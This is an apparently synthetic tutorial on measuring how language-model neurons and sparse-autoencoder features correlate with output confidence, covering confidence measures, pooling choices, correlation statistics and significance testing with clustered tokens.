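# Correlating Internal Features with a Language Model's Confidence: Methods, Significance Tests and Causal Claims

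## Neurons, features and the ways to measure a model's confidence

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes many intermediate numbers along the way, and interpretability research tries to work out what they do. One common method is to run the model on a large set of inputs, record how strongly an internal unit responds to each input and how certain the output is, and look for a relation between the two. The unit is usually a neuron, or a "feature" found using a second network called a sparse autoencoder. The certainty of the output is called confidence, which has at least half a dozen definitions that do not always agree.

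Researchers look for correlations between internal features and confidence partly to catch unreliable answers. An internal signal that rises when the output is uncertain could prompt a system to abstain or pass the question to a person. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, point out that a low-confidence answer to a medical question usually does more harm than a refusal. There is also a scientific motive. On question-answering tasks, language models' probabilities roughly match how often their answers are right. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, took this as a reason to look for mechanisms inside the models that adjust their certainty.

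### The residual stream and its neurons

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, while the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on every position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

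x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

(These equations leave out some normalisation steps.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier blocks have added. This makes experiments easier, because researchers can add or remove one contribution and leave the others as they were.

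A neuron is one entry in the hidden state of an MLP block. Stolfo and colleagues write the block as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The matrix W_in maps the residual-stream vector x to a longer vector, typically four times as long. The function σ then transforms each entry separately, pushing most negative values to zero or close to it, and the results are the neurons' activations. W_out maps these activations back to the residual stream. Column i of W_out is a fixed direction wᵢ, so neuron i with activation nᵢ contributes exactly nᵢwᵢ. Many recent models multiply in a gate before W_out, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, but each neuron's contribution is still an activation times a direction.

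An activation belongs to one neuron, one input and one token position. A prompt of 200 tokens therefore produces 200 activations for every neuron, and researchers have to choose among them or combine them before they can correlate the neuron's activity with the model's confidence.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as polysemantic if it has large activations for at least two distinct concepts and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour on both. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own direction in activation space and keeps those directions nearly at right angles, so that each neuron helps represent several concepts. A neuron whose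 activation correlates with uncertain outputs may therefore also respond to, say, legal prose, and the correlation alone does not distinguish the two.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this mixing. It is a small network, separate from the language model, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An early paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), found the resulting directions easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which documents a large public collection of SAEs from Google, the encoder and decoder are

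f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is usually a residual-stream vector at one layer and one position. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector f(x) whose entries are zero or positive, and mostly zero. Entry j is the activation of feature j. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction dⱼ, a column of W_dec, and adds everything up to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises

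‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in f(x))

so that λ sets the price of using one more feature. Older SAEs penalise the sum of the activations instead of their count. The function σ varies too: ReLU sets negative values to zero, TopK keeps only the K largest, and JumpReLU sets to zero whatever falls below a threshold learned for each feature.

The dictionaries are large. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate SAE for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and each SAE expands 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features. The Gemma Scope 2 collection has SAEs with up to about a million features for one layer, with training targets of 10 to 150 features active at a time.

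The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards faithful reconstruction and sparsity, and includes no term for confidence or any other concept. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that meeting this objective doesn't establish that the SAE has recovered a particular structure in the model, which needs separate evidence. The word "feature" can obscure this distinction. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features that the model itself may represent, whereas Barez and colleagues reserve "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Most SAE studies use the word more loosely, for any direction in the dictionary, so calling something a feature in that sense implies nothing about what it does.

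### Ablation and steering

Researchers change activations in two main ways. Ablation replaces an activation by zero or by its average, to see what the model does without its variation. Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations during a run. For SAE features one formula covers both, and Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, use it in this form:

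r′ = r + (τ − a) d

where r is the residual-stream vector, a the feature's present activation, d its direction and τ the activation the researcher wants. Setting τ = 0 gives zero ablation, and setting τ to the feature's mean gives mean ablation. Steering upward means setting τ to a plus some multiple of the feature's standard deviation. Mean ablation of a neuron works in the same way, with its output direction wᵢ in place of d. Steering directions need not come from an SAE at all; a common recipe subtracts the average residual stream on one group of inputs from the average on another.

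The formula edits r directly instead of swapping in the SAE's reconstruction. Since x̂ never equals x exactly, substituting an edited x̂ would also delete the part of the vector that the SAE failed to capture, and the measured effect would mix the two changes. Adding only the difference avoids this, but Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the edited vector may still be unlike anything the model produces on its own.

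### From logits to probabilities

At the last layer the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, which gives one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits zᵢ. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the softmax. Dividing every logit by the same number greater than one flattens the distribution but keeps the tokens in the same order, so a model can become less confident without changing its answer. Some neurons appear to work in roughly this way.

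Confidence is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single letter. Researchers usually keep only the logits of the available letters and apply the softmax to those. Nourbakhsh and colleagues first combine the logits of the different tokens that can stand for one letter, by taking the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Restricting the softmax to the letters discards the probability the model gave to every other token, so a model that puts only 2 per cent of its probability on the four letters, nearly all of it on B, appears very confident in B.

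The plainest confidence measure is the top probability, max pᵢ. It ignores how the rest of the probability is shared out, which entropy takes into account:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln k, when k options are equally likely (1.386 for four options). It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. High entropy means low confidence, so a feature that correlates positively with entropy is associated with less confident outputs. Researchers often can't get the full distribution for models they can reach only through a vendor's interface. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) combines the unreported probability into a single "other" token, which makes the computed entropy slightly too low.

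The logit margin is the difference between the scores of two competing answers. The denominator of the softmax cancels, so the margin equals a log ratio of probabilities:

z_a − z_b = ln(p_a / p_b)

What a margin measures depends on which two answers a study compares. The top option's score minus the runner-up's measures confidence alone and is never negative. Nourbakhsh and colleagues subtract the score of the strongest wrong answer from that of the correct answer, so their margin also reflects correctness and is negative whenever the model prefers a wrong answer. In their abstention study, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues compare the best real option with the option to abstain, using calibrated probabilities instead of logits.

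Suppose a model gives its four options the probabilities (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) on one question and (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01) on another.

| Measure | (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) | (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01) | Which looks more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.70 | 0.70 | neither |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.914 | 0.698 | the second |
| Margin, first option over second | 1.54 | 0.92 | the first |

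In the second case the model has nearly ruled out two options, which lowers the entropy, but one strong alternative remains, which shrinks the margin. Entropy is the better guide to how many options remain plausible, and the margin is the better guide to how small a change would switch the answer. A feature can therefore correlate with one measure and hardly at all with the other, even though both come from the same distribution and are statistically far from independent. If the correct answer is the second option in both cases, the margin in the style of Nourbakhsh and colleagues is −1.54 in the first case and −0.92 in the second.

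### Longer answers

When an answer has T tokens y₁ … y_T, the model assigns a probability to each in turn, given the prompt x and the tokens before it. The usual summary is the average token log-probability:

(1/T) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Dividing by T keeps long answers from scoring lower just for being long, but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still counts length bias among the measure's faults. Some studies, such as *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), average the probabilities instead of their logarithms. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.63, while the average log-probability is −0.84, which corresponds to a probability of 0.43. A single low-probability token lowers the logarithmic average much more, and in a factual answer that token may well be the name or the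 date. A third variant averages the entropy across positions.

All of these depend on wording. A model may be torn between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", which matters little, or between "Canberra" and "Sydney", which matters a lot, and token probabilities do not separate the two kinds of doubt. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to. Researchers sample several answers to the same question and group them by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other according to a separate language-inference model. They then compute the entropy of the groups:

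H_sem = −Σ_c q_c log q_c

The weight q_c can be the share of samples that fall in group c or, as in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), the summed probability of the answers in the group, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) calculates that with five samples the entropy ranges from 0 bits, when all agree, to 2.32 bits, when no two do. Three answers of Canberra and two of Sydney give 0.97 bits. The method requires running the model several times per question and comparing the answers, and it still gives 0 bits when the model repeats the same false answer every time.

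Verbal confidence is a rating that the model states in words or numbers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) attributes its popularity to the fact that most deployed models do not reveal token probabilities, so asking the model is often the only way to measure its confidence. The abstention study used ten ordered classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range, and collected the ratings in a separate pass after the model had answered. A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false.

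Stated confidence ratings can be nearly useless in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether right or wrong, while the entropy of their logits separates right answers from wrong ones noticeably better. A rating that hardly varies is also hard to correlate with an activation. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence rose with probability-based confidence in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. Its relation to entropy was generally weaker, and it often rose with entropy when it should have fallen. I would be cautious about the entropy result, because that comparison used the average stated score over all the candidate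 options rather than the model's rating of the answer it chose.

### Confidence is not correctness

Measuring correctness requires an answer key, while every confidence measure so far, except the margin that singles out the correct answer, needs only the model's output. Confidence and correctness can combine in four ways. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and chooses among four cities. If it assigns a probability of 0.94 to Canberra and 0.02 to each of the others, it is confident and right. If it assigns the 0.94 to Sydney instead, it is confident and wrong. If it assigns 0.40 to Canberra and 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to Sydney and the other two, it is unsure and right. Swapping the probabilities of Canberra and Sydney makes it unsure and wrong. The entropy is 0.29 nats in both confident cases and 1.28 nats in both unsure ones, so entropy alone cannot show whether the answer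 is right.

Patel and colleagues based their study on this grid. They classed a multiple-choice answer as confident if its entropy was in the lowest quarter for the question set and uncertain if it was in the highest quarter, and they dropped the middle half. "Confident" in their results therefore means confident relative to the same model's other answers. The split is useful because uncertain answers are more often wrong, so in an unsorted set of questions a feature that tracks errors will tend to correlate with entropy too.

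Some papers use "confidence" to mean something other than the uncertainty of a model's output. In *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a footnote defines it as the model's internal representation of correctness. The paper trains its probes, simple classifiers that read the residual stream, on answers labeled correct or incorrect, without using entropy to assign the labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, the probes detected wrong answers far better than semantic entropy or P(True), but on standard question answering they only tied. A correlation with "confidence" in this sense is a correlation with correctness, and on questions where models assign high probability to popular errors, it could even have the opposite sign from a correlation with top probability.

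## Measuring the association between an activation and confidence

To correlate a feature with confidence, researchers build a table with one row per input, one column for the activation and one for the confidence measure. Their choice of inputs, activation and confidence measure can change the result as much as their choice of statistic.

### Building the table

The first step is to choose the inputs. If nearly all the questions are easy for the model, entropy hardly varies and there is little for any feature to correlate with. Mixing subjects can produce a misleading correlation, because a feature that responds to chemical formulas will correlate with entropy if the chemistry questions happen to be the hard ones.

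A relation measured on one dataset may also fail to hold on another. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict the quality of a model's answers from its internal states. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, a simple probe for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.63 when trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, and 0.26 when trained on a different question-answering dataset. Probes trained on each dataset separately still did well, so the activations still contained the information, but its relation to answer quality had changed. These probes predicted correctness, but a correlation between a feature and entropy could shift between datasets in the same way.

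The measured correlation can depend heavily on the token position. Many studies read the last token of the prompt, because the model's answer comes from the output distribution there and only that position can draw on the whole prompt. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues predicted entropy from up to 1,000 SAE features at once, the median correlation between predicted and actual entropy was 0.54 at the final prompt token, 0.30 over the answer options and 0.18 over the question. The low correlation over the question is not surprising, since the model has not yet seen the options at that point.

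Researchers who measure a feature over a span of tokens combine its activations into one number, which is called pooling. Suppose a feature has activation 6 on one token in the middle of a 200-token prompt and 0 everywhere else. The last token's activation is 0, the maximum is 6 and the mean is 0.03. The mean dilutes a brief signal, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out, while the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers. The maximum also tends to be higher for longer texts, because the feature has more chances to fire.

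Most direct comparisons of pooling methods concern targets other than confidence. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen input from the other, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The compliance detectors in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) had a mean AUROC of 0.952 using the last token, 0.932 using the average over response tokens, 0.885 using the maximum and 0.853 using the average over all tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also found the maximum worse than the last token in all six of its comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. But its directions had been fitted at the last token, so this result shows only that they transfer badly to other positions.

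No pooling method is best in general. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the maximum did best on two of three text-scoring tasks and the last token did best on the third. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), which predicted correctness from the entropy of attention patterns, the mean and the maximum were within about 0.02 of each other. Stacey and colleagues found little difference between the last response token and the average over the response, except on new datasets, where the average performed better. A correlation that appears under only one pooling method therefore needs an explanation.

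Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, tried to avoid pooling. They trained a soft prompt of 20 artificial token vectors, placed it after the question and recorded every neuron's activation at those 20 positions. They correlated each neuron's activation with a chosen metric at each position and kept the highest correlation. This still selects a position for each neuron, and the highest of 20 correlations will usually be above zero even when the activations are pure noise. The formula as printed also takes the highest signed value, so a neuron with a correlation of −0.6 at one position and 0.1 at another would count as 0.1.

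The measure of confidence also needs care. For an arithmetic task, Zhao and colleagues used the model's loss on each question, which is the negative log-probability of the reference answer. This metric mixes confidence with correctness, because a model that is confidently wrong has a high loss. The questions on which their selected neuron had its lowest activations were multiplications whose answer could be picked out from the last digit alone. The neuron's correlation with loss may therefore reflect the type of question more than certainty in general.

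### What each statistic detects

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For inputs with activations aᵢ and confidence values cᵢ, whose averages are ā and c̄, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(cᵢ − c̄)² )

It runs from −1 to 1, and r² is the share of the variance in one column that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) compared one coordinate of the residual stream, number 1668, with the top probability for the next token and found r of about −0.7 at layer 13. Lower values went with more confident predictions, and the straight line accounts for about half of the variance. (The paper calls this coordinate a neuron, although it does not belong to an MLP block.)

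Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. It detects any consistent rise or fall, whether straight or curved. If entropy rises quickly at low activations and more slowly at high ones, Spearman's coefficient is 1 and Pearson's is lower. Extreme values also matter less, because the largest activation gets the top rank no matter how large it is.

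Both coefficients can miss a relation that changes direction. Suppose five inputs have activations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and entropies 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. Pearson and Spearman are both exactly zero, although the activation determines the entropy completely. Mutual information detects this kind of relation:

I(A; C) = Σ p(a, c) ln [ p(a, c) / (p(a) p(c)) ]

Mutual information is zero only when the two quantities are independent. If those five inputs were the only possible ones and equally likely, it would be 1.05 nats, which is the whole entropy of the confidence column. It has no sign, so it does not show whether a feature goes with high or low confidence. It is also harder to estimate. With continuous values, researchers have to sort the data into bins or use distances between neighbouring points, and in small samples the estimate depends noticeably on how they do it.

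A different approach divides the inputs into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group and compares the feature's activations. Cohen's d is the difference between the group means in units of the pooled standard deviation s:

d = (ā_high − ā_low) / s

AUROC can serve the same purpose, with the activation as the score. Unlike d, it depends only on the order of the activations, not their values. When the two distributions are normal with equal spread, either measure can be calculated from the other. A d of 0.5 then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, and a d of 1 to 0.76.

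All of these treat one feature at a time. A linear probe combines many:

ĉ = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_m a_m

Researchers fit a probe's weights to the confidence measure on one set of inputs, usually with a penalty on large weights, and then test its predictions on inputs they held back. This test is essential because a probe with thousands of features and a few hundred inputs can fit pure noise. A probe can explain much more of the variance than its best single feature. Cho and colleagues found that none of 24,576 SAE features had a correlation with correctness above 0.238, which is equivalent to 6 per cent of the variance, whereas linear probes accounted for at least 35 per cent. A search for individual "confidence features" could likewise fail even if the model's activations held plenty of information about its confidence.

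A probe's weights are a poor guide to individual features. If two features are near-duplicates, the probe may split the weight between them or give it all to one, even though both have the same correlation with entropy. A probe's predictions can also rise and fall with entropy but be too inaccurate to be useful. For the question span, the predictions of Nourbakhsh and colleagues correlated with entropy at 0.18, but the median R², the share of the variance that the predictions account for, was −0.07. A negative R² means that guessing the average every time would have produced smaller errors.

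### Comparing only the extremes

Studies that compare groups often drop the middle of the confidence distribution, as Patel and colleagues did. This can be reasonable because answers near the median are neither clearly confident nor clearly uncertain, and comparing only the extremes makes a real difference easier to find.

Comparing only the extremes also makes the difference look larger. Suppose activation and entropy are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.30. Comparing the upper half of the entropy distribution with the lower half gives a Cohen's d of about 0.49, while comparing the top quarter with the bottom quarter gives 0.79. Pearson's r computed on the two outer quarters alone would be 0.39 instead of 0.30. All these figures are correct, but readers can't compare effect sizes between studies without knowing how much of the middle each study left out. The d above 6 that Patel and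 colleagues report for their strongest uncertainty features also comes from comparing extremes.

Comparing only the quarters of answers with the highest and lowest entropy also hides the shape of the relation. A feature that rises steadily with entropy can show the same difference between these quarters as one that switches on only for the most uncertain tenth of answers. A feature that is most active at moderate entropy may show no difference. The cut-off can therefore affect which kind of feature a study reports. When Patel and colleagues included the middle half of answers by splitting at the median, the number of features in Llama-3.1-8B that they linked to uncertainty alone fell by 54 per cent, and the number they linked to both uncertainty and error grew 4.6 times.

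Separating low-margin from high-margin answers is also easier than predicting the margin of every answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.739 after excluding intermediate answers, but their predictions of the margin across all answers had a median R² of only 0.117. The two scales are not directly comparable. Still, a system that has to decide when to abstain must also handle intermediate answers, and the AUROC doesn't measure performance on those.

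### Features that are zero on most inputs

SAE features are sparse by design, which causes problems for most of these statistics. Consider an example with ten prompts. Eight have activation 0 and entropies from 0.2 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, one has activation 1 and entropy 1.0, and the last has activation 9 and entropy 1.3. In a second version of the example, the last prompt's entropy is 0.1 and everything else is the same.

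| Statistic | Last entropy 1.3 | Last entropy 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.69 | −0.47 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| Cohen's d, upper against lower half by entropy | 0.72 | −0.56 |
| AUROC, same halves | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Mean entropy when active minus mean when inactive | 0.60 | 0.00 |

A single prompt turns a strong positive Pearson correlation into a fairly strong negative one. The mean activation is 1, so the last prompt contributes 8² = 64 of the total squared deviation of 72, or 89 per cent of the variation in activation. Pearson's r therefore mostly reflects where that prompt lies. Cohen's d has the same weakness. Spearman and AUROC are near their no-relation values, which is a fairer description because the two active prompts give opposite evidence about the relation.

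Spearman has a problem of its own, which is visible in the first column. There the order could not be better. The eight inactive prompts have the eight lowest entropies, and the more active of the other two has the highest. The coefficient is still only 0.70, because the eight zeros share one rank and the entropies do not. In a large sample, a feature that is active on a share p of the inputs cannot have a Spearman correlation with entropy above

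√( 1 − (1 − p)³ )

or below the negative of that. This limit matters in practice. Among the features that Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared at the final prompt token, those from one selection method had a median activation frequency of 0.58, and those from another about 0.0013. The formula gives ceilings of 0.96 and 0.06. Anyone who ranks features by Spearman correlation will therefore favour frequently active ones, and a coefficient of 0.05 for a very rare feature could be close to the strongest relation possible.

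It often helps to test separately whether confidence differs between inputs that activate the feature and inputs that do not, and whether it changes with activation strength among those that do. The last row of the table covers the first test. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) provides some evidence that reducing activations to on/off values need not lose much information. Text classifiers that used on/off SAE features outperformed classifiers trained on the model's hidden states, although versions that kept the strength of selected features did better in some settings. For the second test, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, take the maximum activation over tokens, sort the inputs that activate the feature into bins and plot the model's average predicted probabilities in each bin.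 Such a plot shows a threshold or a reversal that a single coefficient would hide.

No statistic can reliably measure the association if the feature is active on too few inputs. Nourbakhsh and colleagues analysed a feature only if it was active on at least 20 inputs. A feature with an activation frequency of 0.0013 reaches that threshold after about 15,000 inputs on average.

### Counting active neurons

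Counting how many units are active at once avoids the sparsity of single units. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (October 2025) correlated such a count with two confidence measures. They had Qwen3-4B-Think write 64 responses to each problem in AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems from 2024. They divided each response into chunks, 32 tokens long in their main experiments, and recorded each chunk's number of activated neurons, mean entropy and mean self-certainty. Self-certainty measures how far the output distribution is from one that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so higher values mean more confidence.

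The neuron count correlated positively with entropy and negatively with self-certainty, so more neurons went with less confidence on both measures. The text reports the signs and a p-value below 0.05, but not the size of the correlations. The p-value is little help in judging size because sixty-four long responses per problem can yield hundreds of thousands of chunks, and with that many data points a correlation of 0.01 would also give a p-value below 0.05.

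The definition of an activated neuron affects what the result can mean. For each generated token, Chen and colleagues scored neurons by their contribution to that token's logit and kept roughly the top 500 across all layers. A chunk's count is the number of different neurons kept for at least one of its tokens. Since every token supplies about 500, a higher count means that successive tokens used different neurons, not that the model used more neurons at a time. A passage that copies the question or repeats a formula is easy to predict and probably keeps using the same neurons, which alone might produce the correlation.

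Chen and colleagues suggest more broadly that entropy and self-certainty are in effect low-dimensional projections of the activated-neuron states, and that the neurons carry information the two measures discard. As further evidence, they map the responses in two dimensions by how much their sets of activated neurons overlap. The responses form clusters, but responses in the same cluster do not necessarily have similar entropy. The claim about discarded information is plausible and not very surprising, because the model computes its output distribution from its activations and many different internal states could lead to the same entropy. The correlation shows only that one summary of the neurons tends to vary with two summaries of the output, which is weaker than the word "projection" implies. The correlation does not show how the neurons' activations produce the model's confidence.

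On AIME24, correct responses activated fewer neurons than incorrect ones, even at the same point in the text, so length does not explain the difference. Choosing the response with the fewest activated neurons raised Qwen3-4B-Think's accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems from an average of 74.6 per cent to 85.0. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the same rule lowered accuracy from 96.0 to 92.7. The correlations with entropy and self-certainty were measured only on the mathematics problems, so it is unknown whether they hold for code.

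## Statistical significance for a single feature

A feature unrelated to the model's confidence will still show some correlation with it in any finite set of inputs. With 100 inputs, Pearson's r falls outside ±0.2 by chance about one time in twenty. A significance test compares the observed statistic with what chance would produce. The result is easy to calculate but also easy to misread, especially with language models, where a table can have hundreds of thousands of rows that are far from independent.

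### The null hypothesis and the p-value

The null hypothesis is the assumption under test. Here it is usually that the activation and the confidence measure are unrelated across the whole population of inputs from which the researcher drew the sample. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic T at least as extreme as the observed one if that assumption holds:

p = P( |T| ≥ |T_observed|, given the null hypothesis )

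By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, not just the null hypothesis. One such assumption is that nobody chose the analysis for its result. A researcher who tries a feature's last-token, mean and maximum activation, then reports whichever gives the smallest p-value, violates this assumption.

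A p-value is calculated by assuming that the feature and confidence are unrelated, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that there is a 1 per cent chance that the two are unrelated. A large p-value does not show that they are unrelated either. With 30 inputs, r = 0.30 gives p = 0.11 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.60, so the data are compatible with no correlation and also with a strong one. (A 95 per cent interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 per cent of samples.) Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians and people who teach research methods.

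### Standard tests

For Pearson's r on n inputs, the usual test statistic is

t = r √( (n − 2) / (1 − r²) )

If the inputs are independent, the data are roughly normal and the null hypothesis holds, t follows a known distribution. In large samples, values beyond about ±1.96 give p below 0.05.

Researchers who have split the inputs into high-entropy and low-entropy groups can use Welch's t-test, which divides the difference in mean activation by its standard error:

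t = (ā_high − ā_low) / √( s²_high / n_high + s²_low / n_low )

Student's t-test assumes that both groups have the same variance. That is a poor assumption for an SAE feature that fires mostly on uncertain answers, since its activation varies much more in that group. Student's and Welch's t-tests both assume that the group averages are approximately normally distributed, which they won't be if the feature is active on only a handful of inputs.

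The Mann-Whitney U test uses only the order of the activations. Its statistic U is the AUROC multiplied by the number of pairs of one high-entropy and one low-entropy input, so in practice it is the significance test for an AUROC.

### The permutation test

A permutation test builds the chance distribution from the data themselves, with no assumption of normality:

1. Compute the statistic, for example r, on the real table.
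2. Shuffle the confidence column, so that every input keeps its activation but receives the confidence value of a random input.
3. Recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, and count the number h of shuffles whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.
5. Report p = (h + 1) / (B + 1).

A permutation test works with any statistic, including mutual information. According to *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024), its false-positive rate stays at or below the chosen level for any sample size if shuffling leaves the distribution of the data unchanged when the null hypothesis is true. The Mann-Whitney test is a permutation test on ranks.

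The ten-prompt example from the previous section is small enough to check every pairing of activations with entropies. Eight prompts have activation 0, one has 1 and one has 9, so there are 10 × 9 = 90 distinct pairings. In the first version, where r was 0.69, no other pairing gives a correlation as large in either direction, so the exact p-value is 1/90, or 0.011. The t-test gives 0.026. In the second version, where r was −0.47, 20 of the 90 pairings give a correlation at least as extreme, so the exact p-value is 0.22, compared with 0.17 from the t-test.

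With more data, researchers have to draw shuffles at random, and the added 1 in the formula counts the real pairing as one of the possible ones. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) criticises software that omits the 1, because such software can report a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests can raise. The number of shuffles also limits the smallest possible p-value, which is about 0.0001 for 10,000 shuffles. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) rightly labels such values as the floor of the test, not as estimates.

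Shuffling tests whether activation and confidence are independent, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose a feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, always at the same strength, and entropy has the same mean on those inputs as elsewhere but twice the standard deviation. The true correlation is zero. Yet in large samples a shuffle test of r at the 5 per cent level will give a significant result about 32 per cent of the time, because r varies more from sample to sample than from shuffle to shuffle. The two quantities are related, since the spread of entropy depends on whether the feature is active, but a researcher who reports a correlation will be wrong. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) describes DiCiccio and Romano's remedy, which divides r by an estimate of its own variability before shuffling.

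### Tokens from the same document

In their basic form, all of these tests treat each row of the table as an independent observation. But tokens from the same document share a topic, author and style, and their activations and entropies tend to be similar. Two hundred tokens from one document therefore provide much less evidence than 200 tokens from 200 documents.

Economists have studied the same problem in surveys of people from the same town or industry. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give an approximate factor by which the usual variance estimate is too small:

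inflation ≈ 1 + ρ_a ρ_c (m − 1)

Here m is the number of observations per cluster, ρ_a is the correlation between the activations of two tokens in the same document, and ρ_c is the same correlation for confidence. (In a regression, ρ_c is the correlation between the errors, but the difference hardly matters when the overall correlation is tiny.) With 100 documents of 200 tokens and both ρ_a and ρ_c equal to 0.3, the inflation is 1 + 0.09 × 199 = 18.9, so the 20,000 tokens carry about as much information as 1,058 independent ones. A correlation of 0.03 has a p-value of about 0.00002 if the researcher treats the tokens as independent, and about 0.33 after the adjustment.

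| Similarity within documents (activation, confidence) | Inflation | Equivalent independent tokens | p-value for r = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 3.0 | 6,689 | 0.014 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 18.9 | 1,058 | 0.33 |
| 0.3, 1 | 60.7 | 329 | 0.59 |
| 1, 1 | 200 | 100 | 0.77 |

The fourth row is a realistic case. If a study pairs the activation at every prompt token with the entropy of the single answer that follows, the confidence value is the same for the whole prompt, and ρ_c is 1. Even weak similarity matters when clusters are large. Cameron and Miller cite wage data in which errors within US states had a correlation of only 0.032. With 387 people per state and a variable measured by state, the correct standard errors were still 3.7 times the naive ones.

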